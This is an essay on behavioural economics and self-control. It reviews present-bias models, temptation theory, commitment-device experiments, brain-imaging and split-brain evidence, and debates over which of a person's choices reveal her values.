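Economists usually explain this by present bias, which means giving extra weight to immediate rewards. Suppose a person gives full weight to rewards she gets today and a weight of 0.7 to all later ones. Offered $100 now or $120 tomorrow, she compares 100 with 0.7 × 120 = 84 and takes the $100. Offered $100 in 30 days or $120 in 31 days, she compares 70 with 84 and picks the $120. On the thirtieth day the $100 is immediate, so she will switch to it if she is free to change her choice.

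Ordinary impatience does not have this effect. Someone who takes 20 percent off a reward's value for each day of delay values $120 tomorrow at $96, so she also takes the $100 now. But she makes the same choice when both rewards are 30 days further away, because the extra delay reduces their value by the same factor.

The standard formula for present bias comes from Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, who adapted it from earlier work on how generations care about one another. On day *t*, a person values a stream of consumption *c* at

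*U*ₜ = *u*(*c*ₜ) + *β*[*δu*(*c*ₜ₊₁) + *δ*²*u*(*c*ₜ₊₂) + …].

Here *δ* is ordinary impatience and *β* is the extra discount on everything that isn't immediate. In the example, *β* = 0.7 and *δ* = 1. Today, she discounts the day after tomorrow by a factor of *δ* relative to tomorrow. Once tomorrow arrives, she discounts the following day by a factor of *βδ*.

Whether such a person has unstable preferences depends on how we describe her options. If we describe them by delay ("$100 now or $120 tomorrow"), she gives the same answer every day. If we describe them by date, she prefers $120 on 1 July to $100 on 30 June until 30 June comes, when her preference reverses. Dates seem the better description because in May she made a plan for a particular day and later broke it.

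### A person as several selves

Christmas clubs were savings accounts meant to keep money out of reach until December. For many years people used them even though they paid no interest and ordinary savings accounts did. In standard theory, a consumer can't make herself better off by giving up options. Shefrin and Thaler (1978), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, explain the clubs by treating a person as a small organization. It has one "doer" for each period, who controls and cares only about that period's spending, and one "planner", who cares about how satisfied all the doers are. Like an employer with selfish employees, the planner can use methods such as imposing rules or limiting what each doer can spend.

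Shefrin and Thaler borrow a distinction from a book by Donald McIntosh that closely matches the one between stability and unity. A person's purposes are discontinuous if they change over time, and incoherent if they conflict at a single moment. Earlier economists had modelled only discontinuity. Shefrin and Thaler think self-control involves incoherence, since someone who simply wanted different things on Monday and Tuesday would have nothing to struggle against on either day.

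They also point out that changing tastes don't by themselves give anyone a reason to commit. Suppose a man shopping at three o'clock prefers fish for dinner but knows he will prefer meat by dinner time. He has a reason to buy the fish only if he thinks his afternoon preference is the right one. A diner has such a reason to order ahead if he always orders too much when he is hungry and can smell the kitchen.

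Laibson's model treats a person as a sequence of selves who play a game against one another, each in control for one period, with no planner above them. Each self cares about all the later periods, but discounts them by *β*, and predicts what its successors will do. Today's self may therefore put money where tomorrow's self can't quickly reach it, such as in a house or a pension. Laibson estimates that more than two-thirds of American households' assets were of this kind at the end of 1994, though he grants that people also hold them for other reasons.

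The psychiatrist George Ainslie has proposed a third model, in which lasting interests within a person bargain with each other. A smoker has a short-range interest in the next cigarette and a long-range interest in her health. Neither controls the other, but the long-range interest gains ground when she treats today's choice as a precedent. Suppose, with the weights from the example, that she faces the choice between $100 and $120 repeatedly and believes she will always choose as she does today. If *n* more choices are to come, taking the smaller reward every time is worth 100 + 70*n* to her, and waiting every time is worth 84 + 84*n*, so waiting is better once *n* reaches 2. A rule that she expects to keep can therefore replace a Christmas club, though a single lapse may destroy that expectation. In experiments that Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello published in 2001, students were more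 willing to wait for larger rewards when one decision covered a series of them.

### One self who finds temptation costly

Gul and Pesendorfer, who later defended the behavioural reading of preference, showed in *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001) that a person can want commitment without being several selves. The paper opens with the example of someone who would like a vegetarian lunch but knows that by noon she will crave a hamburger. She can choose a vegetarian restaurant in the morning, or go somewhere that serves both and resist the hamburger.

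They ask how she ranks menus, before she is hungry. An ordinary consumer judges a menu by the best thing on it, so an extra dish never makes it worse. Gul and Pesendorfer replace this with a weaker condition, which they call set betweenness. If she likes menu *A* at least as much as menu *B*, then she ranks the two menus combined somewhere between them. Together with standard assumptions about choice under risk, this condition holds exactly when she values each menu at

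*U*(*A*) = max[*u*(*x*) + *v*(*x*)] − max *v*(*y*),

where *x* and *y* each range over the dishes on the menu. The function *u* gives the value of a dish when it is the only one available, and *v* measures how tempting it is. At lunch she picks the dish with the highest *u* + *v*. If a more tempting dish is on the menu, she pays a cost equal to the difference in *v*.

In an example from Columbia University lecture notes, salad has *u* = 4 and *v* = 0, fish has *u* = 2 and *v* = 1, and a burger has *u* = 1 and *v* = 4.

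| Menu | What she eats | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|
| Salad | salad | 4 |
| Salad and fish | salad | 3 |
| Fish | fish | 2 |
| Salad and burger | burger | 1 |
| Burger | burger | 1 |

When the fish is available, she still eats the salad, but resisting the fish lowers her utility by 1. The burger is too tempting to resist, so a menu with salad and burger is worth no more to her than one with only the burger. In both cases she would prefer a menu with only salad.

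One ranking of menus generates both *u* and *v*, and that ranking is the same at breakfast and at lunch. She also combines the two in a settled way, by adding them. So *u* and *v* are not just the planner and the doer under new names, and she is not divided in the sense of the first section. Her lunch is still a poor guide to what she values, because it depends on a craving that she may not regard as a reason for eating anything.

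*Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2002) extends the model to delayed rewards by assuming that only immediate consumption tempts. Suppose an immediate reward brings a temptation worth three-sevenths of its size. Then $100 now counts as about $143 at the moment of choice, more than $120 tomorrow. When she chooses a month ahead, neither reward is immediate, so she picks the $120 if she can bind herself to it. The person with *β* = 0.7 makes the same choices, because 1/(1 + 3/7) = 0.7.

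When the temptation is smaller, the two models differ on whether she would pay to remove it. If the $100 is replaced with $80, both models predict that she will wait, since 0.7 × 120 is more than 80, and 80 plus a temptation of 34 is less than 120. Laibson's consumer has no reason to pay to remove the $80, because she knows that her later self will refuse it. Gul and Pesendorfer's consumer would pay to remove it even though she expects to resist it, because she values the choice between $80 now and $120 tomorrow at only 120 − 34 = 86.

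Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, looked in a laboratory for people who want to remove a temptation even though they expect to resist it. Participants worked on a tedious task during which they might be able to read a story. They first ranked menus that did or did not include the story, and a random procedure then gave some of them the option to read it even though they had preferred not to have that option. Between a quarter and a third ranked the menus as people who want commitment but expect to resist would, and nearly all of those who then faced the story resisted it. This is hard to explain by treating a person as a series of successive selves, because an earlier self should not mind an option that no later self will take.

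Gul and Pesendorfer also prove that when there are finitely many decisions and no chance is involved, a single self with strong enough temptations can reproduce everything that successive selves would do, but successive selves can't reproduce effortful resistance to temptation. So no experiment on choices can establish that a person has more than one self just by showing that the person acts against an earlier plan.

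### Choosing in advance and again at the moment

Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked office workers in Amsterdam to choose a snack that they would receive a week later (*Predicting Hunger*, 1998). Some of the snacks were healthy, such as apples, and others were not, such as chocolate bars. The researchers varied whether people were hungry when they chose and whether they would be hungry when the snack came, by using the hour after lunch and the late afternoon. These are the shares who chose an unhealthy snack in advance:

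| | Would be full next week | Would be hungry next week |
|---|---|---|
| Full when choosing | 26% | 56% |
| Hungry when choosing | 42% | 78% |

When the day came, the researchers let everyone choose again. Many who had asked for fruit now took something unhealthy, and few switched the other way.

Present bias predicts that switch, but it does not explain another effect in the table. How hungry people were when they chose had no bearing on how hungry they would be a week later, yet it changed what they asked for. They seem to have assumed that they would feel the same next week. Someone with a single, unchanging set of values can make this forecasting mistake.

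Work is a better test than food in one respect, because a change in appetite can't explain why people change their choices. In *Working over Time* (2015), Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger had about a hundred Berkeley students divide dull computer tasks, such as transcribing blurry Greek letters, between two dates. The students chose once well in advance and again on the first date. The second time, they gave themselves about 9 percent less immediate work than they had planned, which corresponds to a *β* of about 0.9. In a companion experiment on money, *β* was about 0.97, so people hardly favoured the present.

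Reviews of the wider literature find a similar difference. Stephen Cheung, Agnieszka Tymula and Xueting Wang combined estimates from 62 papers in 2021 and found an average *β* of 0.82 for money and 0.66 for other rewards. Researchers seem to have reported strong present bias more readily than weak, and correcting for this raised the overall average to 0.87. Taisuke Imai, Tom Rutter and Colin Camerer reviewed 28 articles that all used the same method. They also found that results differed between studies mainly because of the kind of reward, though this was less clear after a similar correction. The person in the worked example has a *β* of 0.7, so she is more biased than average. Anyone with a *β* above 0.83 would wait for the $120 in both cases.

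There is good reason to expect little present bias for money, because being paid today is different from consuming today. Gul and Pesendorfer note that someone who can borrow and save should take whichever payment is worth more at the market interest rate, no matter when she makes the choice or how much immediate pleasures tempt her. Experiments on money therefore provide little evidence about self-control, except among people who are short of cash.

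A second weakness of many of those experiments is that they may ask all their questions on the same day, and so only predict that people will change their minds. Ostapiuk (2022), in *Weakness of will. The limitations of revealed preference theory*, gives the usual example. Most people would rather have $105 in 31 days than $100 in 30, but would rather have $100 today than $105 tomorrow, which suggests that they will change their minds once the 30 days have passed. Yoram Halevy tested this prediction in 2015 by questioning the same people again later. At least half of them kept to their earlier choices. Among those who did not, about half had shown no special preference for immediate rewards when he compared their near and distant choices on a single day. Something else had changed their answers, perhaps the same noise that affects repeated surveys.

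### Offers to limit one's own choices

If people foresee their reversals and dislike them, some should accept an offer that makes reversal harder. Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin made such an offer with a bank in the Philippines (*Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, 2006). Customers could open an account that blocked withdrawals until they reached a date or savings goal they had chosen. It paid no more interest than an ordinary account. About 28 percent of those offered the account accepted. After a year, average savings among everyone offered it, including those who declined, had grown by 81 percentage points more than in a control group.

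Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered Filipino smokers a harsher contract in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010). Smokers who signed deposited their own money in an account for six months and then took a urine test. They got the money back if they passed; otherwise it went to charity. Only 11 percent signed, but smokers who were offered the contract were about 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who were not, and the difference persisted in a surprise test six months later.

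Both results could have explanations that don't involve two selves. A locked account protects savings from a husband or a cousin as well as from the saver, so she may accept it more because of her family than because of her own temptations. The smoking contract is harder to explain this way, since the smoker gives up a choice that was hers alone and gets no financial return.

For *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song had about 2,000 American adults install an app that recorded their phone use. Some participants could also set limits for the following day on their time in each app. They weren't paid to set limits, but over twelve weeks they spent about 22 minutes a day less than others on social media, browsers and video. The researchers paid another group to cut down for several weeks. That group's use fell by almost an hour a day, and it was still 19 minutes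 a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped.

The limits suggest that people want to spend less time on their phones tomorrow than they will. The lasting effect of the payments suggests a different problem, habit. A person who reaches for her phone because she did so yesterday may not be weighing today against tomorrow. Allcott and colleagues found that people paid little attention to how habits form and only partly foresaw their own lapses. Their model attributes 31 percent of social media use to problems of self-control, but this figure depends on the model's assumptions. People who sign up for a study of screen time may also be unusually keen to reduce theirs.

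### Accepting and declining for the wrong reasons

Few people will pay much to limit their own choices. In the experiment with Greek letters, 59 percent of students chose a free option that made their first allocation of work more likely to count than their second, but hardly any would pay even 25 cents for it. People may not much mind their reversals, may fail to foresee them, or may want to keep some flexibility. Nora, for example, might not want a contract that fines her for missing the gym even when she has flu.

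Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, show how quickly the value of flexibility can outweigh the benefits of commitment. In one version of their model, the effort of going to the gym on a given day is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and it exceeds the benefit of the visit on at least a fifth of days. Under these assumptions, nobody who believes her *β* is 0.8 or higher will want a penalty contract of any size. Commitment contracts should therefore be unpopular, but Carrera and colleagues counted 33 studies that offered them and describe acceptance as high, so the puzzle may be why so many people accept.

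The participants were 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest, who chose between $80 with no conditions and $80 that they would receive only if they came at least 8, 12 or 16 times in the next four weeks. The second option could never pay more than the first, so choosing it looks like a deliberate attempt at self-control. About 64 percent chose the conditional payment when it required 8 visits, 49 percent when it required 12 and 32 percent when it required 16. The 12-visit contract increased attendance by an average of 3.5 visits among members randomly assigned to it.

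Then the researchers offered members the reverse contract, which paid $80 if they came *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27 and 34 percent accepted. About half of those who signed up to exercise more also signed up to exercise less. No model of self-control predicts this, whether it treats a person as one self or many. Members had not simply confused the two kinds of contract, and the pattern held among people who expected to exceed the limit.

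Carrera and colleagues suggest that people find such contracts hard to evaluate, or like to say yes to whatever someone offers them. Even random mistakes raise acceptance when few people want a contract. If only 5 percent want one and everybody chooses wrongly a tenth of the time, 14 percent will accept (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1). People who make the most mistakes will tend to accept contracts of both kinds. The same could be true of other experiments. Carrera and colleagues point out that 59 percent of the students who transcribed Greek letters chose commitment, but only 33 percent showed present bias in how they divided their work.

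Another result is consistent with this. Half of the gym members first saw a record of their past visits, and in the later rounds of the study they also learned that earlier participants had made four fewer visits in four weeks than they had predicted. This information made them more realistic about themselves and less likely to accept the contracts for more visits. If people signed mainly because they were aware of a divided self, demand should have risen, unless they had realized that they would probably fail and lose the money. Declining for that reason would have been wise by the researchers' estimates, because those who signed were worse off by an average of $8 to $19.

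Despite these mistakes, a self-control problem still appeared when the researchers measured it separately, by asking members what they would pay for a reward on each visit. A member who expects to come 8 times should value an extra dollar per visit at about $8. If she would pay $10, the other $2 suggests that she wants the reward for its effect on her behaviour. Random errors cancel out in this measure, since people can err in either direction. On average, members would pay about $1.78 for each additional visit that an incentive would produce. The estimated *β* was 0.55, much lower than in most experiments, but members acted as if they believed it was 0.84, which means they foresaw only about a third of the problem.

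Some people may learn to use commitment well. Carrera and colleagues cite a study by Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan in which data-entry workers with more present bias were more likely to choose demanding contracts, but only after trying them several times. Among the Filipino savers, women who were present-biased about money accepted the locked account more often, but women who were present-biased about rice or ice cream did not, and there was no clear link between present bias and acceptance among men.

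### Several sets of values, or one set badly carried out?

If Nora had two rival sets of values, she should make commitments against each of them when the other was guiding her choices. She would sign a contract on Monday morning to exercise and another on Friday night to stay away from the gym. In practice, people mostly commit themselves in one direction. Banks find customers for accounts that restrict spending, but there is no market for accounts that stop people saving. The gym members who signed up for fewer visits are an apparent exception, but there is better evidence that they were confused or agreeable than that they wanted to stay at home.

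Laibson's formula suggests a reason for this asymmetry. His selves disagree much less than the word "selves" implies. On 1, 10 and 20 June, the person in the worked example would rather have $120 on 1 July than $100 on 30 June. She prefers the $100 only on 30 June itself, and even then she agrees with all her earlier selves about August. That looks more like one set of values with a standing exception for today than like two sets. Shefrin and Thaler's doers would disagree more deeply, because each cares only about its own period. But such a doer would have no reason to sign up for a diet starting tomorrow, as people often do while overeating today.

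Much of the remaining gap between plans and actions comes from people's mistakes about themselves. They assume that their present hunger will last, overestimate how often they will exercise and overlook their habits. Their choices then fail to express their values, because the choices depend on a false belief or an automatic routine. The people in Toussaert's experiment resisted temptation but still wanted to avoid it. Taken together, these findings make a single set of values that people act on imperfectly the better explanation of most of this evidence.

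This interpretation is not the only possible one. Calling Nora's evenings a failure assumes that her morning plans express her values better, and her choices alone can't justify that assumption. Some people may also be fully divided. One way to test this would be to ask Nora at eight in the evening, when she has just decided to stay in, whether she should go tomorrow and whether she was right to plan on going today. If she answers yes to both, night after night, she has one view and keeps making exceptions to it. If she says every evening that the plan was foolish and every morning that the evening was wasted, she has two conflicting views, and the morning contract reflects only one of them.

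## Brain measurements and split-brain patients

Since choices alone can't show whether a person has more than one self, some researchers have looked for separate selves in the brain. In 2004 Samuel McClure, David Laibson, George Loewenstein and Jonathan Cohen proposed that two brain systems produce the two parameters in Laibson's formula. On their account, the limbic system, which responds to emotion and reward, produces the special weight on immediate rewards (*β*), and the lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the front of the brain, produces the steadier discounting across all delays (*δ*).

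### Immediate and delayed money

McClure's team scanned 14 people with fMRI, which measures blood oxygen as an indirect sign of brain cell activity. Each person chose repeatedly between a smaller sum of money and a larger one that came at least two weeks later. The smaller sum was available that day in some choices, and after two weeks or a month in others.

When one of the rewards was available that day, activity was higher in several areas, including the ventral striatum, deep in the brain, and the medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Lateral prefrontal and parietal areas were about equally active whatever the delay. When people could have had money that day but chose to wait, these lateral areas were more active than the first set of areas. McClure's team concluded that the two systems compete. *Time Discounting for Primary Rewards* (McClure, Ericson and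 colleagues, 2007) extended the finding to thirsty people who chose between drinks of juice or water a few minutes apart.

But a brain with only one system could produce the same difference, as Glimcher, Kable and Louie (2007), in *Neuroeconomic Studies of Impulsivity*, pointed out. Suppose a person values a sum *A* after a delay of *D* days at

*V* = *A* / (1 + *kD*),

a hyperbolic curve, with *k* = 0.05. She values $20 at $20 today, about $12 in two weeks and $8 in a month. An area that simply tracked this value would be more active when the money was available today. McClure's team had tried to correct for differences in value, but they assumed that value falls by the same percentage every week. On a hyperbolic curve it falls fastest at the start, so their correction could leave part of that early fall behind, and it would look like a special response to immediacy.

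A better test is to compare the discounting in a person's brain activity with the discounting in their choices. In a study also published in 2007, Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher offered ten people $20 immediately or a larger sum after one of six delays, from six hours to six months. The immediate $20 was always available, so it could not explain why brain activity varied between choices. Each person made hundreds of choices, enough to estimate an individual discount curve. The most impulsive person's *k* was more than ten times the most patient person's.

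Kable and Glimcher found that activity in the ventral striatum and medial prefrontal cortex closely followed each person's valuation of delayed rewards, for patient and impulsive people alike. If these areas belonged to an impulsive self, their activity should have fallen faster with delay than the person's valuation did. They found no area where activity fell either faster or more slowly than the valuation. Ten people is a small sample, but their design tests the two-system theory more directly than comparing choices with and without immediate rewards.

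Glimcher and colleagues then repeated the experiment with new participants and added choices where every reward came at least 60 days later. Laibson's formula predicts more patience in those choices, since nothing is immediate. But people were just as impatient about waiting beyond day 60 as about waiting beyond today. In *An "as soon as possible" effect in human intertemporal decision making*, Kable and Glimcher (2010) propose that people discount each reward from the date of the soonest one on offer.

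If people followed that rule exactly, a single valuation system could still produce inconsistent choices. Suppose the person with *k* = 0.05 chooses between $20 now, $48 in 30 days and $115 in 60 days, two at a time. She takes $20 over $48, because the $48 is worth 48/2.5, or $19.20, to her. She takes $48 over $115, because the $115 comes 30 days after the soonest reward and is worth 115/2.5, or $46. But when the alternative is $20 now, the $115 is worth 115/4, or almost $29, so she takes the $115 and her choices form a circle.

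The two-system account still has some support. In *Delay discounting without decision-making* (2015), people looked at rewards without choosing between them, and activity in the medial prefrontal cortex and ventral striatum did not differ between delays of 10 and 100 days. That suggests a special response to immediate rewards, though people may have ignored the difference between the two delays because they had nothing to decide.

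Larger reviews support a shared value signal. In *Charting the brain networks of impulsivity*, Gell, Langner and colleagues (2024) combined 46 studies of delayed rewards and looked for places where reported activity clustered more than expected by chance. The areas linked to choosing the sooner reward overlapped with those that tracked subjective value, including the ventral striatum and the lower part of the medial prefrontal cortex. The supposedly impulsive system therefore looks much like the valuation system. No area reliably stood out when people chose to wait, but this is weaker evidence because a real effect could vary in location or be too small to detect.

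### One signal for many goods

Activity in the same areas also seems to track the value of very different things. *Mapping the Neural Basis of Neuroeconomics with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2024) describes an experiment by Chib and colleagues in which activity in one part of the lower medial prefrontal cortex tracked how much people valued money, trinkets and snacks. *The Measurement of Subjective Value and Its Relation to Contingent Valuation* reports a similar match between brain activity and people's rankings of four kinds of goods, including environmental public goods.

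However, these areas respond to more than value. Acikalin, Gorgolewski and Poldrack (2017), in *A Coordinate-Based Meta-Analysis of Overlaps in Regional Specialization and Functional Connectivity*, analysed 466 experiments and found that these areas overlap considerably with the default mode network, a set of areas typically more active when people are not busy with a task. In a study of 18 people, *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category*, the ventral striatum responded both to value and to salience, meaning how strongly something attracts attention, whether it is good or bad. Newton-Fenner, Hewitt and colleagues (2023), in *Economic value in the Brain*, warn that combining very different tasks may also make it harder to tell which areas compute value, so they limited their review to auctions that give people a reason to bid honestly.

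Even a brain signal that tracked value perfectly would not show that a person has one set of values. If Nora's morning and evening outlooks conflicted, the same brain area could track how much she valued the gym under each one. The signal also would not show that her choices express her values, because researchers identify it by looking for activity that matches what people choose or what they will pay. If an irrelevant number raises a student's bid for a keyboard, activity that matches his bids should rise too.

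### Wanting something without liking it

The ventral striatum is one of the main targets of dopamine, a chemical messenger that many people associate with pleasure. Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed in 1993 that dopamine makes people want rewards but does not make the rewards more enjoyable. They put this "wanting" in quotation marks to distinguish it from ordinary desire. It is a pull towards a reward or something associated with it, and according to *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder*, it need not involve a conscious goal. "Liking" is the pleasure of having the reward.

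To separate wanting from liking in animals, experimenters need a sign of pleasure other than the animal's choices. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. In 1989 Berridge, Isabel Venier and Robinson studied rats after destroying almost all the dopamine in part of their brains. The rats stopped eating on their own, but still reacted normally to sugar when experimenters put it in their mouths. In 2000 Cindy Wyvell and Berridge raised dopamine by injecting amphetamine into the ventral striatum. A cue for sugar now made rats work harder to get it, but they showed no more pleasure when they tasted it.

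Evidence from humans supports the same conclusion but is less direct, since it depends on people's reports of pleasure. In 2005 Marco Leyton and colleagues gave cocaine users a drink that lowers dopamine. The users craved cocaine less but enjoyed it as much as before. They also took as much of it, so weaker craving was not enough to change their behaviour. Some patients who take dopamine-boosting drugs for Parkinson's disease start to gamble compulsively or take far more medicine than they need.

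Robinson and Berridge think that drugs can make some people's dopamine systems permanently oversensitive, so that they "want" a drug more and more without liking it more. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024), they defend this theory against critics who doubt that craving is important in addiction or that addiction is ever truly compulsive. The distinction between wanting and liking could hold even if those critics are right about addiction.

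"Wanting" is a problem for revealed preference because it can be perfectly orderly. Suppose a gambler always chooses whichever activity has the strongest pull:

| | Slot machine | Walk | Film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of "wanting" | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Enjoyment | 1 | 3 | 2 |

He chooses the slot machine over the walk, the walk over the film, and the slot machine over the film. One ranking fits all three choices, and he may make the same ones every week for years. If his purchases followed the same pull at every set of prices, he would also pass GARP. But the utility function fitted to them would measure the pull of each activity, and he enjoys the top-ranked one least. His choices would be consistent and stable, but they would not express his values. A brain scan might also miss the problem, since brain activity that matched his choices would follow the same pull.

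Enjoyment isn't the same as value. Someone who sits up all night with a sick friend may not enjoy it, and yet have chosen what she cares about. The gambler's choices fail to express his values only if he doesn't see his urge to play as a reason to play. One way to find out is to ask him at home, away from the lights and sounds that trigger "wanting", whether he would like the casino to refuse him entry. People probably like what they want in most everyday purchases, so a possible gap between wanting and liking is no reason to distrust every choice. The risk of a gap is greatest with drugs, and with products whose sellers control the cues that trigger wanting.

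### Asking each half of the brain

Brain-scanning studies that looked for a second self relied on small differences in activity. In a few patients with severe epilepsy, surgeons have cut the corpus callosum, the thick band of nerve fibres that connects the left and right hemispheres, to stop seizures from spreading across the brain. Each of the separated hemispheres can guide behaviour.

After the operation, these patients seem normal in ordinary life, but experimenters can question each hemisphere separately. A patient looks at a dot while a word appears beside it for about a tenth of a second, too briefly for him to look at it directly. A word to the left of the dot goes to the right hemisphere, and a word to the right goes to the left hemisphere. In most people only the left hemisphere can speak, so patients cannot name a picture shown on the left or an object they feel with the left hand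 (Corballis, 2010).

Patient P.S., a boy who had the operation in January 1976, was unusual because his right hemisphere could understand a good deal of language and spell out answers. In *A Divided Mind*, LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977) read him questions aloud with the key words missing, then flashed those words to his right hemisphere. For example, they asked "Who blank?" and flashed "are you?" He spelled "Paul" in Scrabble letters, mostly with his left hand, though he could not say what words he had seen. He also named his girlfriend and answered that the next day was Sunday.

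When LeDoux and colleagues asked P.S. which job he would pick, his right hemisphere spelled "automobile race". His left hemisphere often said that he would be a draftsman, and repeated this shortly after the session. They also asked each hemisphere to rate 16 words from good to bad, and the right hemisphere consistently gave more negative ratings. About a month later, they asked how much he liked various people and things, again using 16 words. This time the hemispheres gave the same rating to 12 of them and differed by more than one step on only one. P.S. was calm that day, but he had been hard to manage on the day his hemispheres disagreed.

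LeDoux and colleagues concluded that each hemisphere had its own sense of self and its own way of assigning value. P.S.'s answers are the most direct evidence for two sets of values in one person, but they also have simpler explanations. The researchers asked his right hemisphere what job he would pick if he could, and his left what he would like to do for a living. Many teenagers with intact brains would answer one question with a dream and the other with a plan. The gap in the word ratings may have reflected a passing mood, as the researchers hint when they compare the right hemisphere to someone in a bad mood. To establish a lasting conflict, they would have had to ask both hemispheres the same questions on many days.

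P.S. also showed how readily the speaking hemisphere explains actions it did not start. In one test, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken's claw to his left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right, then asked him to point to matching pictures. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel. When they asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere had not seen the snow, so it found a reason that fitted what it had seen. Gazzaniga later named this habit the "interpreter". Healthy people did something similar when they defended choices they had never made, so the habit doesn't require a divided brain.

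### How divided are the patients?

Neuroscientists still disagree about whether the operation creates two minds. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues tested two patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut. Both could detect objects anywhere in view, and often identify them, whether they answered aloud or with either hand. But they could not compare an object on the left with one on the right. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation divides perception but leaves one conscious person in control.

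Lukas Volz, Gazzaniga and their colleagues replied that the hemispheres may be exchanging cues. If the right hemisphere moves the eyes or a hand slightly, the left can notice the movement and guess what the right has seen. Each hemisphere also has some control over the hand on its own side. Pinto and two colleagues answered that such cues could not explain how well the patients did. A 2020 review, *Split-Brain*, says the evidence is hard to interpret partly because there have been few patients and their operations differed. Surgeons cut every connection between the hemispheres in some patients, but only the corpus callosum in others.

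Patients' own reports can't settle whether a split-brain patient is one person or two. According to *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* (2023), some patients find one hand reaching for clothes they don't want to wear, yet they describe this as an annoying movement and not as the act of a second person inside them. But if only the left hemisphere can speak, a second person in the right hemisphere could not contradict that description. *Hemispheric disparity theory* (2026) proposes that each hemisphere has its own experience and that the two overlap so closely that they seem to be one. This theory would still need a test that can distinguish overlapping experiences from a single shared one.

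Findings from these patients are also hard to generalize to other people. They had lived with severe epilepsy, which may have changed how their brains developed. P.S. had his first seizures at about age two, and they began on the left side, which may be why his right hemisphere had so much language. LeDoux and colleagues warned that his case showed what can exist in a right hemisphere, not what normally does.

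Two separate minds in one head could still share the same values. P.S.'s hemispheres had lived the same life until his operation, and they mostly agreed on their second set of ratings. Nora, by contrast, has an intact corpus callosum, and both halves of her brain may know what she promised herself in January. If her morning and evening outlooks really conflict, they could do so without any physical division in her brain.

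## Arguments about which choices should count

A brain scan can't tell an economist which of Nora's outlooks to go by, and neither can a list of her choices. Someone who sets policy still has to go by something. Most behavioural economists would correct her choices for errors and use whatever is left, a procedure that Hausman calls preference purification. The reasoning behind it runs like this:

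1. People are better off when they get what they value.
2. People who made no errors would choose what they value.
3. The choices a person would make without errors all fit one ranking.
4. Policy should therefore follow that ranking.

In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein consider a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever is at the front of the counter. The director has to put something there. Thaler and Sunstein advise her to pick the display that leaves customers better off by their own judgement, which they take to be what customers would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Cerigioni's method of setting aside automatic choices is a narrower version of this approach.

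Hausman defends purification but finds the opening premise too strong. People often choose for the sake of others, so he treats a purified preference as evidence of what is good for a person, not as what her good consists in. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, describes someone whose choices would mislead us about his welfare even though he makes no mistake. This person splits a prize evenly with a partner because he would feel guilty about taking it all. He might be happiest if someone else forced the whole prize on him, but no choice of his could reveal that, because choosing to be forced would make him feel just as guilty.

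Most of the dispute, though, is about whether error-free choices would fit a single ranking.

### The rational agent inside

When energy companies sell identical electricity at different, complicated tariffs, many households fail to pick the cheapest, though they would clearly rather pay less. But Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, point out that the ranking of tariffs in this example comes from the prices, not from anything in the customer's head. By contrast, in an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Already having the mug is a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, but we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

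Infante and colleagues imagine a man called Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but perfect information, intelligence, memory and self-control. Thaler and Sunstein's argument requires SuperReasoner to choose the same food wherever the cake is placed. He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he can't work out from these facts alone how much health the pleasure is worth. If his reasoning doesn't settle that, he may simply take whichever catches his eye, and it is hard to say what rule of good reasoning he would break. He could force himself to settle on a ranking, but it would be partly arbitrary, and there would be no reason to attribute it to Joe.

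According to Infante and colleagues, purification therefore assumes that Joe contains an inner rational agent who has already settled every such question, and that his psychology only gets in the way. Dual-process theory doesn't show that such an agent exists. Slow thinking may often correct or support fast thinking, but that is no reason to expect slow thinking to produce a complete ranking by itself.

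The statistician Leonard Savage described correcting one of his own choices. In a problem devised by Maurice Allais, he first chose $500,000 for certain over a lottery with a 10 percent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 percent chance of $500,000 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. He then chose a 10 percent chance of $2,500,000 over an 11 percent chance of $500,000. Together, these choices violated his own theory of rational choice. He imagined each lottery as a draw from 100 numbered tickets and saw that, within each pair, 89 of the tickets paid the same whichever option he took. Only the other 11 tickets mattered, and in both pairs they offered a choice between $500,000 for certain and a 10 in 11 chance of $2,500,000. He preferred the certain $500,000, so he reversed his second choice and said he had corrected an error.

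Infante and colleagues find nothing wrong with Savage's reasoning, but they see no reason to think that it led to the only correct answer. Savage trusted his feeling about the eleven tickets more than his feeling about the original lotteries. Someone who trusted the original feelings more could reflect just as carefully and give up expected utility theory.

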